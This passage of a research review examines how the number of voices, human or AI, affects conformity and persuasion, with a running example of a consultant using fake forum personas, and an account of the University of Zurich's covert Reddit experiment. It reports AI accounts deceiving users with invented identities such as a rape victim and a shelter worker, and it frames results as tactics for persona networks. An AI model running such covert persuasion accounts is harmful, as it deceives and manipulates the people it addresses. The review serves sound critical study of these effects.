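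When people answered publicly, each extra opponent raised conformity by only about 0.06 standard deviations in face-to-face groups and 0.03 in booths. When they answered privately in booths, the condition closest to Omar reading the pool thread at home, each added about 0.09. One opponent produced an effect of 0.40, two 0.66, three 0.99 and four 1.24, and seven had no more effect than four. The average effect per opponent fell from 0.40 with one to 0.33 with three and 0.18 with seven. The first opponent had the largest effect and later ones added less, so these results don't show the acceleration Asch found.

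Only eleven experiments measured private answers in booths, with just one experiment for each number of opponents except three. A study by Gerard and colleagues covered every number from two to seven, but it used male participants when the number was even and female participants when it was odd. Bond adjusted for the sex of participants, but eleven results are too few to establish how conformity changes with the number of opponents.

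In the four experiments where people met the majority face to face but answered privately, conformity fell as the majority grew, from 1.47 standard deviations against the smallest majorities to 0.63 against the largest. Bond had not expected this and suggests that suspicion or reactance explains it. Either could produce this decline, but four experiments are too few to establish it.

A study by Campbell and Fairey, which Bond also reviews, suggests why the first voice has little effect in some experiments and a large effect in others. They asked 210 students to estimate numbers of dots after hearing from nobody, one person or three people. When students had little chance to inspect the dots and the others' answer was plausible, the first person made more difference than the two additional people. When students could see the dots well and the others' answer was far off, the two additional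 people made more difference. Most of what personas post is more like the first case. Omar cannot check the cost of heating the pool by looking at it, and the engineer's figure is believable. The first account to mention it may therefore have most of the effect, and Omar may need a crowd to persuade him only when a claim contradicts what he can see, such as a claim that the pool has already closed.

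The type of question also seems to matter. Insko and colleagues asked 203 students to judge colours and found that four people influenced them more than one did, with the largest difference when the students answered publicly and when they believed that the question had a verifiable answer. This suggests that adding voices would help the consultant more on the size of the repair bill than on whether a town ought to have a pool, although judging colours is very different from either.

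Few of the experiments in Bond's review involved opinions. In two small studies by the psychologist Stang, participants gave their opinions privately after learning those of people who were not in the room. In the first, with 30 participants, influence rose as the number of others increased from one to four, then fell at eight. In the second, with 300, influence rose up to four and did not change at eight or twelve. The campus newspaper survey, in which people signed below other people's names, found influence still growing at twelve. These results support a large effect from the first few voices but conflict on whether additional voices increase influence.

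### Several people with several arguments

Conformity experiments show people only other people's answers, whereas personas also make arguments. The psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty isolated the effect of multiple sources in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes* (1981) by presenting students with either one or three speakers and either one or three arguments. Three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave the same three arguments. Three speakers who repeated a single argument did not have this advantage. Students reported their own attitudes to the experimenters, not to the speakers.

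The researchers argued that each new speaker leads listeners to pay fresh attention and so think harder about an argument than if the same person had carried on talking. This explanation does not depend on conformity. The students who had heard three speakers also listed more favourable thoughts about the arguments. Two further results fit this explanation. When the arguments were weak, extra speakers made the message less persuasive, because closer attention exposed the weakness. In a companion experiment, the advantage of several speakers disappeared when the researchers distracted the listeners.

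Unlike Asch's figures, this finding suggests that the effect of the consultant's extra accounts depends on the quality of his arguments. Splitting five good arguments among five accounts should make them more persuasive than one long post by Anne, but if three of the five are poor, the extra accounts could do harm. A resident who scrolls past the thread while watching television may not think about the arguments enough for the extra accounts to help in this way, though they might still notice that everyone seems to agree.

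In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), Harkins and Petty tested whether the advantage of having several speakers depended on listeners regarding them as independent. It disappeared when they told some students that the speakers had prepared their arguments together as a committee, and returned when they described the committee's members as people with different perspectives. In an older experiment by the psychologist Wilder, which Bond mentions, people described as members of a discussion group had less influence than the same number described as separate individuals, even though they had all formed their opinions before any discussion.

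An engineer, a father and a gardener who seem to have met by chance in a forum thread are close to the ideal set of speakers. The same experiments suggest that readers who learn the accounts belong together would probably treat them much like one source, which would undo the effect. But Harkins and Petty only compared one speaker with three, so their work establishes that a multiple-source effect exists but not whether it levels off at four accounts or continues to grow up to forty.

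### When one voice sounds like several

An operator may need fewer accounts to make an opinion look popular than to change minds. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) asked people to read statements by members of a group and judge how widely the group held an opinion. In one condition three members expressed the opinion once each, and in another a single member expressed it three times. People rated the opinion as most widespread when it came from three members, but almost as widespread when one member repeated it, even though they could see that the same person was speaking each time.

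The researchers propose that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take this familiarity as a sign that they have heard it from many others. They mainly measured perceived consensus, and the opinion itself stayed the same, so this is close to the comparison that Asch never made. The result implies that much of the apparent popularity an opinion gains from several voices comes from repetition, which one persistent account could provide. The early experiment with synthesised book reviews seems to conflict with this, because five voices made a book seem more popular than one voice did. The two results are compatible if extra voices matter more when each says something different, which is also what Harkins and Petty found for private attitudes.

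In a real forum, a resident who posted the same opinion five times would look like a crank, and a moderator might step in. With five accounts, the consultant can repeat himself without anyone noticing, which may help him as much as appearing to be five people.

The students in Harkins and Petty's experiments discounted speakers who had worked together, which seems to conflict with the illusion of consensus that Yousif, Aboody and Keil found. Participants in the latter experiments did not discount reports that shared a primary source, even right after saying that agreement between independent sources deserves more belief. These experiments measured private confidence in a conclusion and kept the number of reports the same throughout, so they do not show how much a third or fourth report added.

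*Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) resolved part of the conflict. The researchers suspected that participants had been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent. When the researchers made that independence explicit, participants were better at giving more weight to the genuine consensus. People apparently can take shared origins into account if they have clear information about them. The word “committee” makes a shared origin clear immediately, while a citation at the bottom of an article does so only for readers who stop to think about it, and the pool thread has neither.

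*Majority Rules* (2019), a review by Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, helps to explain why results in this area vary so much. Mercier and Morin looked at experiments on whether adults and children take account of a majority's size, competence and independence. They found that people often do so sensibly when the cues resemble those of everyday life, such as a few identifiable people each giving an opinion, but do worse when the same information is abstract, such as a percentage. If that is right, five named neighbours who talk to each other should affect Omar more than a statement that 83% of residents support the sale. A persona network presents opinions in the form that people are best at using, but without the independence that would make their agreement evidence.

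### Likes, votes and download counts

People also see vote counts online that don't show who voted. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single fake vote on a social news site. Over five months, they randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. The fake downvotes had no comparable lasting effect, because later readers tended to correct them with upvotes.

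Comments were assigned to the three groups at random, so their content was effectively the same across groups. The experiment measured how people voted, not whether they came to agree with the comments. Herding appeared in the politics, culture and society, and business sections, but not in every section of the site. The results give the consultant a strong reason to buy the first like on the father's post, but they don't show whether a thirtieth would help, because nobody in the experiment saw more than one fake vote on a comment.

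Popularity can also attract more popularity, so the effect on one reader is a poor guide to the final outcome. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website, often called the Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no download counts. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", and these visitors could see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

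Because all eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, any difference in a song's success between worlds had to come from chance and from visitors' influence on one another. When visitors could see download counts, the gap between hits and failures was larger and hits were harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Here too the outcome was behaviour, in this case downloads. A download shows that someone wanted a song, but songs at the top of a list also get more listeners, so the results reflect both reach and persuasion.

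The counts in that experiment were genuine. In a sequel, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) falsified them, which is closer to what an operator does. After letting real download counts build up, they inverted the ranking for some of the site's 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs gradually recovered, and participants who saw the inverted ranking downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests they were less satisfied with what it offered them.

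The two music experiments suggest that faked approval works best on things of middling appeal and has trouble suppressing things people strongly prefer. Listeners can judge a song within a minute or two, but residents who approve the sale of a pool because of a popular post will not find out for years whether it was a mistake. The kind of correction that helped the best songs recover may therefore come too late or not at all.

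### A committed quarter

All these studies concern what one person does after seeing what others think. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how large a minority must be to change what a whole group does. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, paired players looked at a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Players could not see the group as a whole, but after enough rounds with different partners, everyone in a group was using the same name.

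The researchers then added confederates who always proposed a new name, whatever their partners did. Their share ranged from about 15% to about 35% across groups. Groups switched to the new name when the share was at least roughly 25%, and otherwise kept the old one. The shift was sharp, as threshold models predict, and a few confederates more or fewer could decide the outcome.

The experiment measured behaviour. It also held content constant unusually strictly, since one name for a stranger's face is as good as another and the confederates had no arguments to offer. The players had no reason to believe the new name was better. They switched because they earned money by matching their partners, and only when they expected enough partners to use the new name. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what it takes to change Omar's opinion of the sale. It is more relevant to forum customs,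 such as which term residents use for the sale or whether they treat opposition to it as normal. Even for customs the figure is not constant, because the researchers' model predicts that the tipping point changes with how many past encounters people take into account.

In Asch's classroom, three opponents had as much effect as fifteen, so an operator could use the same few accounts for an audience of any size. A tipping point depends on a share of the group, so the operator would need more accounts for a larger group. On a forum with 20 active residents, the consultant would need 7 accounts to make up a quarter of the participants. With 200 active residents, he would need 67, each with its own history and manner, and each taking part often enough for residents to keep running into it.

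## Experiments in which people face several AI agents

Almost all the voices in the experiments so far belonged to people. In a persona network they belong to programs, and readers who know or suspect this may give less weight to their agreement. Song and colleagues' experiment with one, three or five AI agents came close to testing whether the number of voices still matters to such readers.

### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

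Participants discussed by text chat whether self-driving cars belong on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to chat with one, three or five agents, each with a name and a cartoon face. The agents argued for the participant's view on one topic and against it on the other. Their arguments came from a fixed script, which a single agent delivered alone and multiple agents delivered in turns. The language model GPT-4 supplied only short replies that acknowledged what the participant had written or asked a follow-up question.

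Before and after the chats, participants answered five questions about each topic on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers scored movement towards the agents' position as positive and movement away from it as negative. They give the number of people analysed as 93 in one passage of their article and 94 in another, or about 31 for each number of agents.

When the agents disagreed with the participant, opinions moved an average of 0.509 points towards the agents' position if there were three agents, but 0.161 points away from it if there was one. The difference of 0.67 points is statistically significant and equals about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a chat of around twelve minutes. The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the spread of scores, is roughly 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

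The result is best stated as a difference of 0.67 points between the effect of three agents (0.509) and that of one (−0.161). Dividing the first figure by the second gives −3.2, which is meaningless as a measure of how many times as persuasive three agents are. A ratio would be unreliable even if the lone agent had done slightly better, because its true average effect could lie anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.13, and small changes near zero greatly alter the ratio. Three agents would be five times as persuasive as one if the lone agent's effect were 0.1 and fifty times as persuasive if it were 0.01, although nobody could notice the difference between those two effects in practice.

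On video games, three agents again did better than one (0.327 against −0.219), but the number of agents made no detectable difference on self-driving cars (p = 0.92) or when the agents took the participant's side (p = 0.54). The researchers therefore found a difference in two of four overlapping tests of opinion change. The test statistics for those two correspond to p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, while the usual correction for four tests would require 0.0125. That correction is strict when the tests share data, but the result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

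Five agents had no significant advantage over one. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, arguing that unanimous disagreement from five agents may have felt like a threat to participants' freedom to decide. But they did not measure reactance, and report no significant difference between five agents and three. The effect may have levelled off, or the five-agent group's result may have been low by chance. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point fall between three agents and five would need about 150 people per group, roughly five times as many as this one had.

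Other results from the same experiment fit poorly with a reversal. When the researchers asked participants how the opposing agents had influenced them, 18% of those who faced one agent described at least some change of mind, compared with 29% of those who faced three and 37% of those who faced five. The five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the others. Among people who faced three agents, younger participants tended to move further, so the age difference, if it had any effect, should have raised the five-agent result.

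Five agents did seem to have an effect when they agreed with the participant. Song and colleagues measured how far each opinion lay from the middle of the scale, and found that this distance grew by 0.58 points with five agents and 0.13 with three. They conclude that a larger group of agents strengthens the views people already hold. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the number of agreeing agents did not affect movement towards the agents' position. For someone who starts on the agents' side of the scale and stays there, the two measures are the same. The measures differ only if some people cross the middle, and anyone who crosses and ends up farther from the middle than they started counts as having become more extreme. The result for a single agent, 0.25, also lies between the other two, so the effect did not increase steadily with the number of agents.

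### Whether pressure explains the result

Song and colleagues asked participants about informational influence, such as whether the agents had persuaded them, and normative influence, such as whether they had felt they had to agree. Ratings of informational influence were similar whatever the number of agents, but ratings of normative influence were higher with five agents than with one. On video games, the average normative rating rose from 2.9 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Some participants also described pressure in their own words: one in the single-agent group, four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One compared the five agents to “a high school clique that I wasn't a part of”.

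The researchers infer that groups of AI agents change people's minds through social pressure rather than by making an opinion seem more likely to be correct. People may think of several agents as one system repeating itself, in which case the agents' agreement would not be evidence that the opinion is correct. If so, the participants gave in to the pressure even though they reasoned as Omar should about the pool thread.

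The pressure explanation has some weaknesses. When the topic was self-driving cars, participants also felt more pressure with more agents, but their opinions moved no further. Participants recorded their final opinions in a survey for the researchers after the chat ended, and pressure to please a group should weaken once the group is gone. Even with five agents, most people reported no pressure. The agents' agreement may also have worked as evidence without participants being aware of it, since people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds.

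The experiment controlled the arguments more strictly than the rest of the conversation. Agents in the larger groups praised one another's points (“I couldn't agree with Cody more”), which a lone agent could not do, and the host that ran the chat sometimes remarked that all the agents agreed. One participant said that the remark “for a split second made me feel like an outsider”. Part of the effect of three agents may therefore come from explicit statements of consensus. This makes little difference to the consultant, who can have his accounts thank and congratulate each other as often as he likes. But the estimate of 0.67 points is for a group that openly agrees, and separate accounts that never mention one another might have a smaller effect.

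The instructions told everyone in the experiment that the agents were programs. If the advantage of three agents is real, the number of AI voices can affect people even when they know the voices are not human. The older experiment with synthesised book reviews suggests the same, since its listeners could hear that the voices came from a computer.

### Majorities, dissenters and converts

Song and colleagues' agents were always unanimous, but in the pool thread Priya objects and the father begins as an objector too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, studied groups whose agents could disagree with each other. They wanted to distinguish compliance (going along with others) from conversion (a genuine change of belief). Each of their 127 participants discussed one question of fact and one of value with three GPT-4o agents. In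 one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two gave support. A third condition began the same way, but one supporter switched to the opposition in the third of four rounds and the other in the fourth. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 at the start and again during the rounds.

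On questions of fact, a unanimous majority changed opinions the fastest and the most. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that its effect was larger than that of the gradual condition by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the round. Opinions changed least in the condition with a lone dissenter. On questions of value, the differences between the three conditions were smaller and less consistent.

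These figures measure the size of the change but not its direction, so a participant who moved ten points away from the agents counts the same as one who moved ten points towards them. In Lee and Lee's statistical model of the whole experiment, a unanimous majority produced 3.7 points more change than the gradual condition (p = 0.012). When they took direction into account, the difference was 4.0 points, but it was less certain and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The unanimous majority therefore clearly moved people more, but the evidence that it persuaded them more is weaker.

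The stronger effect on factual questions may help explain Song and colleagues' uneven results. The number of agents mattered for their video-game topic, which partly concerned a factual claim about what causes violence, whereas whether to allow self-driving cars is closer to a value judgement. With only two topics, this explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with what Insko and colleagues found when students judged colours.

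Confidence followed a slightly different course from opinion. On factual questions it rose quickly against a unanimous majority, and by the middle of the discussion it was 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations higher than against a lone dissenter. In the gradual condition it rose later, but it finished 0.77 standard deviations above the lone-dissenter condition. Lee and Lee suggest that people experience growing agreement as accumulating evidence, even when the information has not changed. An operator might value a gain in confidence more than a change of opinion, because a resident who is sure of an opinion is more likely to repeat it to others.

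Some participants became more attached to their original view. People often inferred that agents were working together when the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, and they reported resisting. In groups where two agents supported the participant, some participants dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. In the gradual condition, some people suspected orchestration when agents switched sides without giving a reason. These are participants' own accounts, and Lee and Lee did not vary the signs of coordination to test whether they led to resistance. The accounts do suggest that a staged conversion needs a stated reason. The father in the pool thread says that the repair bill changed his mind, and he attaches a condition about buses. If he had simply announced that he now favoured the sale, he might have exposed the whole group as coordinated.

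The experiment cannot measure the multiple-source effect because it had no condition with a single agent. Its closest comparison is between facing three opposing agents and facing one opposing agent with two supporting ones. These conditions also differ in how many supporters the participant has and how many messages argue each side. Lee and Lee describe the pattern of agreement as a signal that is “independent of content”, but three opposing agents also produce more opposing text than one does.

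In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI agent urge 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or better balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent, called Yuu, listened alongside the participant. They added a listener rather than another persuader because adding persuaders had backfired in earlier research. In a 2009 experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues, people who faced more persuaders all pushing the same way felt more alienated, and fewer gave in. Yuu was always sceptical at first. In two conditions it was persuaded in the third of five turns, and in another it never was. In some conditions, Yuu and the participant first had a short chat about everyday habits, which the researchers call an icebreaker.

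Sasaki and Inaba measured attitudes on a five-point scale. They report the average differences between conditions, which readers can use to calculate how each version of Yuu compared with having no second agent.

| Second agent | Attitude change compared with having no second agent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, after an icebreaker | +0.27 | No |
| Persuaded, no icebreaker | −0.16 | No |
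| Never persuaded, after an icebreaker | −0.36 | Yes |

The persuader did much better with a companion who came round than with one who held out, with a difference of 0.625 points when both had chatted with the participant first. But the experiment does not establish that a persuaded companion helps the persuader more than having no companion. Without the icebreaker chat, the persuader did slightly worse with a persuaded companion than with none, though the difference could easily be chance. Only the unpersuaded companion had an effect clearly different from having no companion, and it made participants harder to persuade.

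The turn-by-turn ratings suggest that much of Yuu's apparent influence as a convert may come from undoing resistance Yuu had itself encouraged. In the first two turns, while Yuu was still doubtful, participants accepted the message less than people who faced the persuader alone. Their acceptance jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave in. Asch's experiment with a deserting partner showed the same pattern, and the father's conversion may likewise do little more than remove the support he had given Priya.

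Several details of the design could have inflated the jump. Before the chat, participants practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which drew their attention to the behaviour being tested. They also rated each turn after the chat, when they could see the whole conversation. The attitude measure asked people how they usually ate before the chat and how they would like to eat after it, so some of the measured change is the gap between habits and intentions. That gap should be similar in every condition, so the comparisons between conditions still hold.

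Among people whose companion changed its mind, the icebreaker added 0.425 points, more than any version of Yuu added compared with having no companion. Anne's posting history serves the same purpose as the icebreaker and may be more useful to the consultant than a sixth or seventh account. However, Sasaki and Inaba did not test a condition in which the persuader itself befriended people first.

### Groups that mix people and agents

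In all these chats, one person faced a panel of agents. On a forum, many people also read one another, and the share of voices that are artificial may matter more than their number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied that share in a game for 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in a sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and earned more money the closer the two were in meaning. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of all players' final sentences, where 1 would mean identical.

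| AI agents among 24 players | Share | Consensus in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.725 |

Consensus rose slightly with three agents in the group, fell with eight or twelve (a third or half of the group), and recovered with eighteen. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the different starting points of people and agents. The agents all ran on the same model and described the figure in similar terms from the first round, while the people's descriptions varied widely. Three agents adapted to the people around them. Eight or twelve drew players towards one way of describing the figure while the people drew them towards another, and eighteen brought the remaining people round to the agents' way of speaking. Players ended up using words such as “rabbit” and “sit” in the group with three agents, and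 listing triangles and squares in the group with eighteen.

Nobody had told these agents to coordinate or promote anything. They behaved as a bloc because they were copies of one model, which is also why several AI judges amount to only about two independent ones. An operator who runs every persona on a single model might get some unplanned agreement.

The recovery at 75% partly reflects the group's makeup. With 18 agents among 24 players, 55% of all pairs consist of two agents and only 5% of two people, so the group's score would be high even if the agents agreed mainly among themselves. Chen and colleagues did find that the six people moved a long way towards the agents' initial style, so the consensus included people too. But those people agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They had adopted wording they did not particularly like,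 which makes sense when matching a partner earns money.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers seem to have run only one group for each share of agents, judging by the reported numbers of human players (24, 21, 16, 12 and 6). Their significance tests treat players as separate observations, although the players in each group copied one another. Without several groups at each share to compare, like the Music Lab's eight parallel worlds, nobody can tell how much of the dip in the middle comes from the share of agents and how much from chance differences between the groups. Additional runs at 33.3% also suggest that the dip is fragile. With a smaller model from the same family, consensus was 0.725, close to the level of the group with three agents.

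In another of those runs, Chen and colleagues told eight agents, a third of the group, to stick to their own wording as far as possible. Consensus was about 10% weaker than with agents given no such instruction, though the agents shaped more of the ideas in the agreement that remained. These agents resemble the committed quarter that switched whole groups in the face-naming game, but those confederates all proposed the same name, whereas each agent only kept its own sentences stable. Also, unlike a name, a sentence can be partly right.

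People in the game earned money for describing a shape in the same words as a stranger. The outcome throughout was similarity of wording, and the game involved no arguments or opinions. Chen and colleagues present their results as a measure of when coordinated AI swarms could steer discussion unnoticed, which goes well beyond what the game tested.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used the question of whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, on which people do have opinions. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim, with a small majority in favour. Each participant read the statements at their own position and its neighbours, chose the one that “this group would most likely agree with”, and rewrote it to better fit the group's view. The rewritten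 statement then went to the next set of participants, for eight rounds in all. One network contained only people. In another, half the contributions came from Grok, the language model built into the social network X, and the researchers did not tell participants which statements those were.

The mixed network ended with less disagreement. The researchers coded each statement as for, against or neutral and calculated the variance of opinion, which would be zero if all 25 positions had the same view. The variance finished at 0.20 in the mixed network and 0.45 in the human one. No statements against the claim remained in the mixed network, although only a slight majority had supported it at the start.

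Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these networks only once and call the results preliminary. They also ran 21 AI-only networks under the same instructions, and their reported uncertainty for those implies that single runs typically fell about 0.3 above or below the average. The human and mixed networks differed by 0.25, which is less than that. Runs with people may vary less, but nobody has checked. The agents also had no side to promote, because they were told to express what the group would accept. Participants were asked what others would agree with, so the results are mainly evidence about perceived consensus, not about whether anyone changed their own mind about meat.

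### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | AI agents | What participants knew | Was content constant? | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 | That the agents were AI | Arguments yes, remarks about agreement no | Opinion and felt pressure | Three opposing agents moved opinions 0.67 points further than one; five had no significant advantage over one |
| Lee and Lee | 3 | That they were chatting with AI agents | No | Opinion and confidence | Unanimous opposition changed factual opinions fastest, though direction was less certain |
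| Sasaki and Inaba | 1 or 2 | That the agents were AI | No, a model wrote the messages live | Intended eating habits | A companion who held out reduced persuasion by 0.36 points; a convert had no significant advantage over no companion |
| Chen and colleagues | 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 of 24 players | That any partner might be AI | Same picture, no arguments | Similarity of wording | Highest consensus with few agents, lowest with a third |
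| Gaubert and colleagues | None or half of contributions | Not which statements were AI-written | Same starting question, later statements varied | Participants' idea of the group's view | Less disagreement in the one mixed network |

Only Song and colleagues compared one agent with several that gave the same arguments, so the evidence for a multiple-source effect in this group of experiments comes from fewer than a hundred people. The other four experiments show that the behaviour of additional agents can matter as much as their number. A second agent helped or hindered persuasion depending on whether it conceded, and three agents slightly strengthened consensus while eight disrupted it.

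The agents in the three panel experiments did not pose as people, which is the purpose of a persona. Song and colleagues' explanation implies that posing would make a group more persuasive. If people discount agreement among AI agents because they imagine a single system behind them, they should stop discounting it when the agents appear to be a retired engineer, a father and a gardener. Informational influence would then add to whatever pressure the group already exerts. Harkins and Petty's experiment with a supposed committee of human speakers supports this.

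Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from AI agents themselves. After the game, they showed players nine of their past exchanges and asked whether each partner had been human or AI, and how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. Players were less willing when they thought the partner was AI, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale, after adjusting for how similar the two descriptions were and how close the partner's was to the group's. Because the players were only guessing, the style of the descriptions may explain their reluctance, since a stiff or peculiar sentence could seem both artificial and unattractive. The six people in the group with eighteen agents showed the opposite preference.

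Concealment could also increase resistance. Priya has more reason to care what five neighbours think than what five programs think, and so more reason to resent the neighbours if they gang up on her. A reader who detects that the personas are fake may also discount everything the group has said, a risk that open AI agents do not face. Lee and Lee's participants reacted badly to signs of coordination even among agents that were not pretending to be anyone.

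A direct test would show people the same five posts under either one name or five. Half the participants would be told that programs wrote the posts, and the rest would believe that people did. If five names had a larger advantage over one among those who believed people wrote the posts, the difference would be the part of the effect that depends on the disguise. Researchers could do this in a laboratory and tell participants the truth afterwards, instead of deceiving the public as the University of Zurich's team did on Reddit.

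## Field experiments on Reddit, including the University of Zurich study

Laboratory participants know that researchers are watching them, which may affect how readily they change their minds. A team linked to the University of Zurich avoided this problem by experimenting on users of Reddit, a site of many separate discussion forums, without telling them. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's AI-operated accounts posed as ordinary members of the forum r/changemyview. The researchers never formally published the study, but a copy of their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is still available and describes the design and main results.

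A member of r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Direct replies to the post must challenge at least part of the opinion, but replies further down may agree with it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster publicly marks it with a delta. In a thread that the researchers reproduce, a member proposed paying teachers more in subjects with staff shortages. Someone objected that English teachers would resent better-paid physics teachers, and the poster gave that comment a delta for raising “factors that I previously ignored”.

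### How the accounts worked

The researchers' software first skipped any new post that required knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models lacked. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments.
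- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of the model GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised replies. For each post, the software produced sixteen candidate replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the post appeared and always within three hours. A researcher read every comment to check for harmful or unethical content.

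Many of the comments included an invented life story. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* summarises the moderators' announcement, which lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have “seen firsthand” the damage done by a “men vs women” narrative.

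Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI-written comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify its 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity. This category includes ordinary jobs as well as histories of abuse, so the figure does not show how often the accounts made claims as extreme as the moderators' examples. All of these identity claims were false, since the program writing them had no job or personal history. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, public disclosures also indicate that the Zurich researchers instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

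### The claim of three to six times human persuasiveness

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts during the evaluation period. The researchers excluded posts that were no longer on the forum, which left 478. They compared the rates at which AI comments on these posts earned a delta with a baseline rate for human comments that replied directly to posts.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human baseline |
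|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

News reports usually round these rates to 17%, 18%, 9% and 3%. The researchers' claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from dividing the AI rates by the human rate. The last column uses less rounded figures, so its range is slightly wider.

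The experiment provides no good evidence that profiling the posters helped. The personalised replies did better than the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the three groups were about equal in size. The community-aligned replies did worse than the generic ones by 7.8 points, which is barely statistically significant. Training a model to imitate successful members may have made it only about as persuasive as they are. But the generic condition's sixteen candidate replies also came from three models instead of one, and this variety may have given the judge better replies to choose from.

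The comparison with people is harder to interpret. The human baseline pools comments from many threads, which can make an average commenter look unusually persuasive. Suppose one post gets 10 direct replies and another gets 90, and each poster awards one delta. The pooled rate is 2 deltas for 100 comments, or 2%. Someone who wrote one average comment in each thread would have a 10% chance of a delta in the first and a 1.1% chance in the second, or 5.6% on average. That is almost three times the pooled rate, even though this person argues no better than anyone else. The AI accounts also posted about once per thread, so their rates may be inflated in the same way. The size of this effect depends on the mix of busy and quiet threads, which the researchers do not report.

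A second comparison in *Can AI Change Your View?* largely avoids this problem. The researchers calculated a separate delta rate for each user who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies had a higher rate than 99% of these users, and than 98% of a group of experts who had earned at least 30 deltas. The community-aligned replies had a higher rate than 88% of users and 75% of experts. This comparison supports the claim that the AI accounts outperformed most regular members better than the pooled baseline does. However, the researchers do not say whether a user's comment count included replies further down a thread. If it did, people's rates would be low partly because many of those replies are not attempts to persuade the poster.

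People on the forum also put less effort into a typical comment. A member may write two quick sentences, whereas each AI comment was chosen as the best of sixteen, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments had a median length of 226 words. Three quarters of the AI comments referred to outside sources such as laws or research, while earlier studies of human comments on the forum found that most made no appeal to authority. An operator can use all of these advantages, so they count towards what an operator could achieve, but they do not show that a model argues better than a person who tries equally hard. Speed is a less likely explanation, because the researchers report that their results held after they accounted for how soon each comment appeared.

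The rates are less certain because the researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%, which were deleted after the AI accounts had replied. A poster who lost interest and deleted the post was probably less likely to have awarded a delta, so the remaining posts may overrepresent people who were open to persuasion. The researchers do not say whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline. In the worst case, where none of the 583 posts produced a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%.

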